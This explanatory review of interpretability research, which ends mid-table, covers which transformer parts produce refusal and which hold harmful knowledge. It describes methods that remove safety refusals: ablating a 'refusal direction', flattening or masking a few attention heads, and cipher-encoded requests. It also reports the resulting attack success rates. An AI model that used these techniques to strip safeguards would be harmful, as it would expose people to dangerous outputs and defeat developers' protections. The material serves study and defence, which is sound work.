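# Which transformer components carry refusal behavior and which carry harmful knowledge

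## Transformer components, refusal and the tests that locate them

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and picks up facts and procedures, some of them dangerous. Further training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. This later training changes what the model outputs but may leave what it learned earlier in place. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks built mainly from attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers disagree about whether refusal comes from attention heads, MLP layers, or many components of both kinds. There is more agreement that harmful knowledge is stored mainly in the MLP layers.

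Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, show with a small example why refusal and knowledge need to be located separately. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) for attacks on websites, and the model declined. They then ran the same prompt while holding one internal quantity, which tracks refusal, at its average value for harmless prompts. The answer now began "A botnet! A botnet is a network of infected devices". The intervention added no information about botnets, so whatever the model wrote about them was already in its weights. However, the definition of a botnet is widely known, and the opening of one answer shows little about how useful the rest would have been to an attacker.

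### Inside a transformer block

A transformer processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned code for the token (its embedding). The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block adds two things to it:

x_next = x + a + m

Here x is the residual stream entering the block, a is the attention layer's output and m is the MLP layer's output. Researchers say a component "writes" to the stream when it adds its output to the stream.

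An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and learned weights determine where it reads. The MLP layer, the feed-forward part of the block, then computes a new vector m at each position, using only x + a at that position. Because this input includes what attention has just added, m depends on a.

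Attention must play some part in refusal, because only attention can carry information from the dangerous words of a request, which are at earlier positions, to the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its reply. Researchers disagree about whether the attention heads deliver something close to a finished refusal signal or information that MLP layers then turn into one.

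In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a block. A small router activates a few of them for each token, and m becomes a weighted sum of their outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask whether individual experts, as well as whole layers, carry refusal behavior or harmful knowledge.

After the last block, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word.

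### Recognition, refusal, knowledge and generation

Discussions of model safety often conflate four things that can occur separately. *Harmfulness recognition* is internal information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model then refuses. *Refusal* is the output behavior of declining a request. *Harmful knowledge* is the facts and procedures in the weights that could help someone cause serious harm. *Harmful generation* is the ability to turn that knowledge into a usable answer.

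In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues separated recognition of harm from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to a fixed template that follows the instruction. At the end of the instruction, prompts cluster by whether they are harmful. At the end of the template, they cluster by whether the model refuses, so harmful requests that the model accepts lie among the harmless ones it accepts.

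Adding a direction from either position to the activations of harmless requests makes the model refuse them. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence that the directions differ, because a direction that simply promoted negative words would also yield "No". A reader raised a related objection in a comment on the paper's online summary, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words without any deeper decision to decline.

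*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts is weak and peaks at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer (1 would mean identical directions).

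A model's knowledge of harmful topics can also be separated from its ability to generate harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, selected for their role in producing harmful answers. Such answers became much rarer, even when refusal was not preventing them. Yet the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, which suggests that the knowledge itself had remained. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a safeguard that corrupts the answers an attacker gets after removing a model's refusals. The rate of fatal errors in the written answers rose sharply, but scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge never fell by more than noise.

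### The refusal direction

Much of the work on where refusal sits starts from a measurement that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published in June 2024. They ran a model on harmful and on harmless prompts, recorded the residual-stream vector x at a given layer l and token position i, averaged it within each set and subtracted:

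r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful prompts − mean of x(l, i) over harmless prompts

They used 128 prompts of each kind and measured only at the template tokens after the instruction, which gave one candidate vector per layer and token position. For each model, they kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of prompts, judged by whether removing it stopped refusal and adding it caused refusal.

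The main experiment removed this direction while the model ran by subtracting every activation's component along it. The tests covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and used 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these instructions, but removing the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. In the reverse experiment, adding the direction at one layer led the models to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

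Most other abilities survived the removal. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse. None of these exams specifically tests dangerous knowledge, but like the botnet case, the results suggest that refusal can be removed without erasing the rest of what the model learned.

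The direction's meaning is less certain. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and acknowledge that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger". This ambiguity is hard to avoid because the vector is calculated from two sets of prompts that differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

Marshall and colleagues found another problem with removing a direction. Removal sets the activation's value along that direction to zero, which may not mean "no refusal". They argue for using the average value on harmless prompts as the baseline instead. In one model they tested, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain removal produced strings of nonsense, while the corrected version produced fluent text.

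For the question of components, the larger limit is that the residual stream is a sum. At the input to block l it equals

x = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₍l−1₎ + m₍l−1₎

The refusal direction is a difference between average activations, and each activation is a sum of layer outputs, so the direction is also a sum of contributions from every earlier attention and MLP layer. (The embedding cancels because the template token at that position is the same in every prompt.) Attention could supply nine-tenths of the direction in one model and MLP layers nine-tenths in another, yet the total could be the same vector in both, and removing it from the stream would not reveal the difference. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Arditi's result, which establishes that the direction exists and can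 be suppressed, but not which components write it. An intervention after the 16th block, for instance, acts on the combined output of 16 attention layers and 16 MLP layers.

Even a full breakdown of the sum would leave out how components depend on each other. An MLP layer may write the refusal direction only because an earlier attention head supplied the cue, in which case the explanation should include both.

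### What each test can establish

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "harmful", from an activation vector u. It usually has the form σ(w·u + b), where w and b are learned and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

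A good probe shows that the information is present in u, but the model may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They explain that a successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the behavior.

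An MLP layer's output can score well merely because its input already held the information. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore also train probes on the residual stream just before and just after each component adds its output. If AUC rises, the component made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate. A flat result suggests that the component's information was redundant.

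*Attribution* estimates how much each component adds directly to an output or to a direction. For a component c, Siu and colleagues take the difference between its mean output on harmful and on harmless prompts, r_c, and compute its share of the refusal direction r:

α_c = (r_c · r) / ‖r‖²

A share of 0.2 means the component supplies a fifth of the direction, and a negative share means it writes in the opposite direction. The shares of all the earlier components add up to 1. Weng and colleagues instead convert the residual stream into vocabulary scores before and after each component acts, and record how far the scores shift from compliance words toward refusal words. Both methods count only direct contributions. If a head's sole effect is to make a later MLP layer write the refusal direction, they credit the MLP layer with the whole contribution.

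*Ablation* means removing or neutralizing a component and recording what changes. If refusal disappears, the component was necessary for it on those prompts. However, replacing an output with zero can push the network into states that never occurred in training, so a lost behavior may reflect general damage. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, includes a warning about this risk for its own zeroing mode. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component's average output a slightly more principled substitute, since zero has no special meaning.

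A small ablation effect can also be misleading, because some networks contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating the first head would then show only about 30% of what it normally contributes.

What an ablation shows also depends on what the experimenter measures afterward. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads by attribution and tests MLP layers by zeroing them and measuring the change in the activation's projection onto a refusal direction. The MLP test provides evidence about an internal signal but does not establish whether the model would still refuse.

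*Pruning* is the ablation of individual weights. Orgad and colleagues score each weight W by W · ∂L/∂W, where L is the model's loss on a given harmful answer (low when the model assigns that answer a high probability). This product estimates how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They then prune the weights that most support harmful answers, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. They claim only that the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers, since a model with all its other weights set to zero cannot function at all.

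*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt or in another model. To study refusal, researchers can pair a harmful prompt that the model refuses with a closely matched harmless one that it answers. Copying an activation from the harmless run into the harmful one tests necessity, because refusal should break if it depends on that component. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is sufficient to produce refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two versions noising and denoising, and warn that they can give different answers. If refusal requires signals from both component A and component B, noising either one will break it, but denoising only one will not produce it. If either signal is enough, noising only one will leave refusal intact, but denoising either one will produce it.

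Sufficiency results need particular care late in the network. An MLP layer near the end has already received everything that earlier heads supplied during the harmful run, so patching in its output may restore refusal completely. This would show that the signal passes through that layer, but not where it began. Path patching, which alters only the connection between two chosen components, can help trace the route. Siu and colleagues use "sufficient" in another sense. They call a set of components sufficient if removing the refusal direction from only that set's outputs has the same effect as removing it everywhere.

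In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, each of these interventions supports the claim that a particular type of change at a particular place alters refusal on the tested prompts. These results do not establish that the place is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts or other methods that get past a model's refusals). The tests measure different things, so they can identify different components in the same model and all be correct.

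### Measuring answers and knowledge

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The rate is hard to interpret without the test conditions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate on 159 test requests was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

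Phrase lists are the crudest way to judge replies. They count any reply without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success, so they would count the nonsense that Marshall and colleagues got from their recurrent network. This is a serious flaw for experiments that damage a model on purpose, because a model that produces nonsense can get the same score as one that no longer refuses.

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tries to measure whether an answer would help the person asking. It combines 313 forbidden prompts in six categories with a judge model that marks whether the reply refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

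score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply that does not refuse, with full marks for specificity and a 3 for convincingness (the middle of the scale), scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The rubric favors higher scores, at least in the wording that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, because a judge torn between 4 and 5 should give 5.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT against human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT's rubric by 0.012. They also found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal tended to make answers worse. The same jailbreaks lowered the quality of answers even from Dolphin, a model with no refusals left to overcome because its makers had trained its safety behavior away. A low StrongREJECT score can therefore mean either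 that a model refused or that it was unable to answer well. For that reason, Orgad and colleagues bypass refusal before using StrongREJECT to study harmful generation.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test of harmful knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing yields 25%. The paper describes a set of 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026) uses a set of 3,668 (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry). To avoid helping attackers, the question writers kept to material that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous information, so WMDP measures harmful knowledge only indirectly.

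Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A method that only disrupts the model's answers on dangerous topics would also lower the score, so a low score does not by itself show that the model has lost the facts behind the questions.

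## The case that refusal depends on attention heads

The request "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" is dangerous because of the word "bomb", and only attention can carry information from that word to the position where the reply begins. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) conclude that any safety-related activity in individual neurons of MLP layers must come from transforming a signal that attention heads have already written to the residual stream. On this view, the components to look for are heads that read the harmful word and heads that turn the signal from it into a refusal.

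The premise holds for transformers (the recurrent network that Marshall and colleagues tested has no attention heads), but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. An MLP layer at the position of "bomb" processes that token and could mark it as dangerous before any head copies it. Only experiments can show whether heads carry a refusal signal, and whether so few carry it that disabling them would stop refusal.

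### Six heads in Llama-2

In December 2023 Arditi, who later led the work on the refusal direction, published patching experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. The prompts all had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 harmful objects such as a bomb or a gun and 16 harmless ones such as a pie or a teddy bear. Arditi measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" as the next word minus its score for "Sure", then copied activations from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one and checked whether this difference rose.

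As expected, patching the whole residual stream had a strong effect at the object's position in early layers, where it swaps pie for bomb, and at the last position in late layers, where it swaps the output. It also had a less obvious effect in layers 5 to 15, at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn. Patching that token at layer 9 made the model refuse while still talking about pie. Most of the effect at this position came from attention outputs in layers 5 to 10, where six heads stood out. Patching only those six heads moved the model toward refusing harmless requests, and doubling their contribution made the refusals explicit.

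In the opposite test, Arditi tried to suppress refusal on harmful prompts by replacing the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless run and, separately, by ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. Arditi concluded that the six heads are sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

Arditi did suppress refusal with another intervention, which was to average the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract that vector from the residual stream at the same position. This would make sense if several components write similar signals and the six heads are only some of them. In their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues studied the signal instead of the heads. The 2023 experiments provide only narrow evidence about heads because they cover one model, one sentence pattern and one kind of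 danger.

### Ships and Sahara

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, got the result that had eluded Arditi: they disabled a single head and Llama-2-7b-chat answered most harmful requests. Their method, which they published in October 2024, starts from a score called Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score). For a harmful query q and a head h, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the head working and with the head disabled:

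Ships(q, h) = KL( p(next token | q) ‖ p(next token | q, h disabled) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A safety-trained model begins nearly every reply to a harmful query with a refusal phrase, so Zhou and colleagues take a large divergence to mean that the model is moving away from refusal. The model could instead be moving toward nonsense, so they also generate full answers with the top-scoring head disabled. They estimate that their method takes 6 hours of GPU time, compared with about 850 for methods that generate an answer for every head.

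Zhou and colleagues disable a head in two ways. A head normally compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, then uses the results to compute a weighted mix of value vectors. Flattening, which they call "undifferentiated attention", multiplies the query or key weight matrix by a tiny number ε. Every comparison then comes out close to zero, so at position i the head gives each of the i available positions an attention weight of about 1/i. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output now comes from an average of the value vectors so far. Shrinking, which they call "scaling contribution", multiplies the value weight matrix by ε instead. The attention weights stay the same, but the head's output h becomes εh, which is practically the same as zeroing it.

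Flattening one head raised attack success from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over three sets of harmful queries, and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model built on the same base. One head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. These figures make the case for heads look strongest, but Zhou and colleagues chose the head separately for each query. An attack success rate of 0.64 therefore means that for most queries, flattening some head got an answer, and it could have been a different head each time.

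To find heads that matter across a whole dataset Q, they changed the score. They stack the final-layer activations for all the harmful queries into a matrix M and factor it as M = UΣVᵀ (a singular value decomposition), where the leading columns of U capture the main ways in which the activations vary from query to query. They do the same with head h disabled and add up the angles between the leading columns of the two matrices:

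Ships(Q, h) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ

A large total means that disabling the head has greatly rotated the model's representation of the dataset. The search procedure, Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm), uses this total to build a group of heads. It starts with none, tries adding each head in the model, keeps the one that gives the largest total, and repeats, usually stopping at five or fewer.

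At the dataset level, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7b-chat was 0.72. The paper's introduction attributes this to one head, but its comparison with other methods attributes it to three, or 0.018% of the parameters. Flattening one fixed head in this model added 0.63 to attack success on a query set called Malicious Instruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench, almost as much as choosing a head for each query. The gains peaked at three heads and then fell because the model began to produce meaningless strings, which the judge counted as failures. The effect was weaker in Vicuna, where flattening one fixed head added 0.13 and 0.24 on the same two sets.

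The size of these effects depends partly on the test conditions. Zhou and colleagues ran the main tests with a bare template that labels the query and the answer, reasoning that a system prompt would add safety of its own. With Meta's official template and its one-line system prompt, flattening raised attack success from 0 to a little over 0.3. They judged replies by checking them against a list of phrases, with filters to catch repetitive and very short replies. Since the list included words such as "However" and "illegal", a harmful answer with a warning attached would have counted as a refusal.

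More puzzlingly, shrinking groups of one to five heads instead of flattening them changed attack success in Llama-2-7b-chat by no more than 0.03 at the dataset level. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their view that safety heads work by extracting the crucial information from the input, so a head that attends to everything equally misses the malicious part. They add that other parts of the network may preserve an ablated head's influence. That may be right, but if refusal depended on these heads' output, nearly erasing it should have weakened refusal. Alternatively, a flattened head may itself do damage. The strongest one, head 26 in layer 2, is near the bottom of a 32-layer model, so an unusual vector added there passes through almost the entire network. The damage would have to be fairly selective, because flattening only slightly lowered the model's scores on five standard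 tests of reading and reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that counts against a simple version of their thesis. They replaced all the attention weights in the aligned Llama-2-7b-chat with those of the base model, which had had no safety training. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the original. They infer that the heads' contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining. If so, safety training can teach a model to refuse without relying on changes to its heads, most likely through changes to the MLP layers instead. The heads could still be indispensable for carrying the evidence to where the model uses it.

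Both models date from 2023. For somewhat newer ones there is Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, whose tests include Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They rank heads by how far each head's output extends along the refusal direction, in either sense, and mask the top ones. Masking 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads turned a refusal into a step-by-step harmful answer. Like Zhou and colleagues in their first experiment, they make a new ranking for each prompt, and 50 heads is about 5% of the total, which is a good deal less concentrated than one head or three. Heavier masking also damages the models. With 200 heads masked, 46% of the replies from the older Qwen-7B were of the kind that apologizes for not knowing what the user means, and beyond that point outputs became too short or incoherent to judge. (Huang and colleagues treat the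 concentration as a weakness and propose a training method that spreads refusal over more heads.)

These studies identify different heads as important, even in the same model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Arditi's six heads are in layers 5 to 10, the strongest head by the Ships score is in layer 2, and the heads that Huang and colleagues find most consistently are in layers 12 and 16. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because an early head that reads the harmful word and a later head that writes the refusal direction could be steps in the same process.

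### Chains of heads

Chu and colleagues test for such a chain using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They define *detection heads* as those that attend much more to this word from the end of the prompt when the word is harmful. They define *refusal heads* as those whose output points most strongly along a refusal direction while the model writes its reply. The researchers then swap the detection heads' outputs between the two runs of a pair, leaving everything upstream unchanged, and measure how much the refusal heads' contribution changes.

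In five of six models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs in the refusal heads, and putting the harmful output into the neutral run closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads in most of these models, though most of the effect of removing the harmful signal doesn't pass through this link. Chu and colleagues also zeroed the MLP neurons that write most strongly along the refusal direction, which weakened the refusal heads even more than zeroing the detection heads did. They therefore place these neurons between the two groups of heads in the circuit, which makes their account less purely about attention than their initial argument.

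Heads can also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal and tracked its score through the text. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the chain of thought. There is no such drop when the same template follows a harmless request, so heads must be bringing in information from earlier text. Yin and colleagues fed each head's output to the probe separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. This is good evidence that a few heads can determine whether a refusal signal reaches the answer, but it doesn't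 show which components produced the signal.

### Frank's gate and amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a chain of attention heads involved in refusal. A head in the middle layers, the *gate*, responds to sensitive content and triggers later heads, the *amplifiers*, which strengthen the push toward refusal. Frank ran the full analysis on three open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of prompts for each. Each pair has a sensitive prompt and a matched control. The Qwen pairs concern political censorship rather than dangerous requests. For example, one prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its control asks the same about the Berlin Wall.

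Attribution does not find the gate. In Qwen, where the gate is head 17 of layer 17, it ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to refusal words. Frank reached it by weakening a "sensitive content" direction in each candidate head's activation, keeping the ten heads for which this mattered most, and then running an *interchange* test on those ten. Interchange is activation patching in both directions. For each pair, Frank takes the short answer that the model gives to the control prompt and measures how unlikely the model finds that same answer after a prompt p. Call this ℓ(p), the average negative log-likelihood per token. The gap to be explained is

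G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

and a head h gets two scores, each a share of G:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with h taken from the control run)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with h taken from the sensitive run) − ℓ(control)] / G

A head that does well on both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate for the gate, and one that does well on necessity but poorly on sufficiency is a candidate amplifier. In the *knockout* test, Frank then zeroes the gate's output and checks whether selected later heads contribute less to refusal words.

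| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weaken after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are small, but the effect in Qwen is statistically significant. Frank flipped the signs of the results at random 10,000 times, and the combined score never reached the gate's real value. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, against 3.9% for random heads at a similar depth. The gate's attention pattern also fits its proposed role, concentrating on the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and on punctuation in controls. The amplifiers mostly attend to formatting tokens, as expected if they boost a signal already in the residual stream.

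It is less clear what total the percentages are shares of. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model censors anything, so part of G must come from the difference in topic. This could make a head that matters for refusal look less important than it is. Qwen also refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen, and gave evasive, slanted or factual answers to nearly all the rest. Its gate may therefore have more to do with handling censored subjects in general than with refusal.

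Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not run the knockout test on them. The best candidate heads had necessity scores between 1.0% and 4.7%. The top-ranked head can depend on the screening method. In Llama-3.3-70B, a head in layer 77 ranked first in one screen and a head in layer 26 ranked first in another.

### Whether the models still refuse

These scores all measure internal signals, and the main objection to the gate comes from Frank's own tests of the models' written responses. In a first round with 30 harmful requests per condition and automated scoring, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 both before any intervention and with the gate ablated. Refusals fell to 18 only after an intervention on 26 heads across several layers. In Gemma, intervening on all the identified bands of heads together only reduced refusals from 30 to 29.

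Frank then generated 720 Phi outputs and had people score 198 of them, 33 per condition, without knowing which condition each output came from. Two raters agreed on 194.

| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated scoring | Refusals, human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate alone | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Group in layer 13 (5 heads in the human test) | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
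| 7 heads in layer 16 | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| Top 10 heads across layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

The ten-head result supports the attention view, because disabling ten of Phi-4-mini's 768 heads (about 1.3%) removed three-quarters of its refusals. However, the raters judged only whether a reply refused, so the 25 replies that didn't count as refusals may include some that were useless or confused. The result is also evidence against any account in which one head, or one layer's worth of heads, controls refusal. With 33 outputs per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect of the gate alone, but not a large one (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8).

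Adding the gate's signal affects refusal more than removing it does. Frank rewrote 120 harmful requests in a letter-substitution cipher, with examples of the cipher in the prompt. Phi refused none of them and mostly treated them as puzzles to decode. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the plain-text version at the last token of the prompt, Phi refused 58 of the 120, by an automated count that no human checked. Arditi's experiments with Llama-2 showed the same pattern, where six heads could induce refusal but removing them did not weaken it. Inserting the activations of ten heads did not make Qwen refuse any of the ciphered prompts, but this was a weak test because the same automated count found only nine refusals to the plain-text prompts.

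MLP layers also contribute to the signal Frank measures. In Qwen they supply about 23% of the direct attribution across the full range of 120 prompts, and about 61% when all the prompts concern one topic. When Frank applied interchange to whole MLP layers and measured the effect on an internal direction, the top layers had necessity values of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. An MLP layer is far larger than a single head, so a larger effect is expected. The gate still had a measurable effect of its own on prompts where the MLP share was high.

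Frank responds that the gate triggers the refusal cascade while other components carry most of the signal to the output, so nobody should expect the gate to contain the whole refusal mechanism. This explains why attribution overlooks the gate. It does less to explain why Phi still refuses when the gate is removed, since a cascade with only one trigger would not start. Something else must be able to trigger it, either other heads or the MLP layers, whose contribution Frank has not yet broken down.

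## The case that MLP layers produce refusal

Llama-2-7b-chat kept refusing when Zhou and colleagues replaced its attention weights with a base model's, which would make sense if MLP layers produce refusal. Researchers who take this view agree that refusal also needs attention. They argue that attention identifies a request as harmful, that the MLP layers turn this information into a tendency to refuse, and that safety training mostly changes the MLP step.

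Weng and colleagues gave the fullest version of this account in October 2026. They call the first step recognition and the second refusal writing. To test the account, they compare base models with the *instruct* models made from them by further training (post-training). If they are right, a base model should already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as its instruct version, and the two should differ in how strongly their MLP layers promote refusal.

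### Measuring refusal writing

The main comparison covers 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It uses 100 pairs of prompts from JailbreakBench, each containing a harmful and a harmless request with closely matched sentence structures. For every layer of every model, Weng and colleagues trained one probe on the attention output and another on the MLP output, using 70 prompt pairs for training and 30 for testing.

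Averaged over layers, attention outputs were easier to probe than MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream made the prompts easier to separate. MLP outputs also carried information about harm, but it was apparently redundant, because adding them to the residual stream did not make the prompts easier to separate.

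For refusal, the researchers use the shift in vocabulary scores from compliance words toward refusal words. If z(h) stands for the vocabulary scores that a residual-stream vector h would give after the last layer, the Refusal Evidence Score is

RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r(h)) − log Σ exp(z_c(h))

The first sum runs over eight refusal tokens r, such as "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable". The second runs over eight compliance tokens c, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". RES is the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the refusal tokens divided by that of the compliance tokens. The Refusal Writing Score (RWS) is the change in RES when a layer adds its output to the stream:

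RWS_attention = RES(x + a) − RES(x)

RWS_MLP = RES(x + a + m) − RES(x + a)

A layer that promotes "I" on every prompt would get a high RWS without responding to harm. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the average RWS on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Summing these differences over all layers gives the *net writing* of attention and of the MLP layers.

The two totals add up to the gap in final RES between harmful and harmless prompts, because each layer's starting RES is the previous layer's final RES and the intermediate values cancel. The initial embedding adds nothing to the gap when the template token at that position is the same in every prompt. In Qwen3-8B, attention's net writing is −1.9 and the MLP layers' is 16.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are about 0 and 12.3. By this measure, the MLP layers supply essentially all of these models' extra lean toward refusal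 words on harmful prompts. The MLP layers' net writing exceeds attention's in all 18 instruct models.

### What post-training changes

Post-training increased the MLP layers' net writing in all 18 pairs, but increased attention's in only 12. It did not systematically make harm easier to decode from either MLP or attention outputs. The account that MLP layers produce refusal predicts this pattern.

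Three further measures describe how the writing changed. The first is the share of positive MLP writing that comes from the final quarter of the network. The second, cancellation, divides the total writing against refusal by the total writing toward it, so a value above 1 means the layers write more against refusal than toward it. The third, specificity, checks whether the layers just write more strongly in every direction. It divides the positive writing for the refusal and compliance words by the median for 16 control sets of random tokens, so a value near 1 means the writing is not specific to refusal.

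| Measure | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Final quarter's share of positive MLP writing (median) | 23.0% | 63.9% |
| Cancellation, MLP layers | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Cancellation, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Specificity, MLP layers | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

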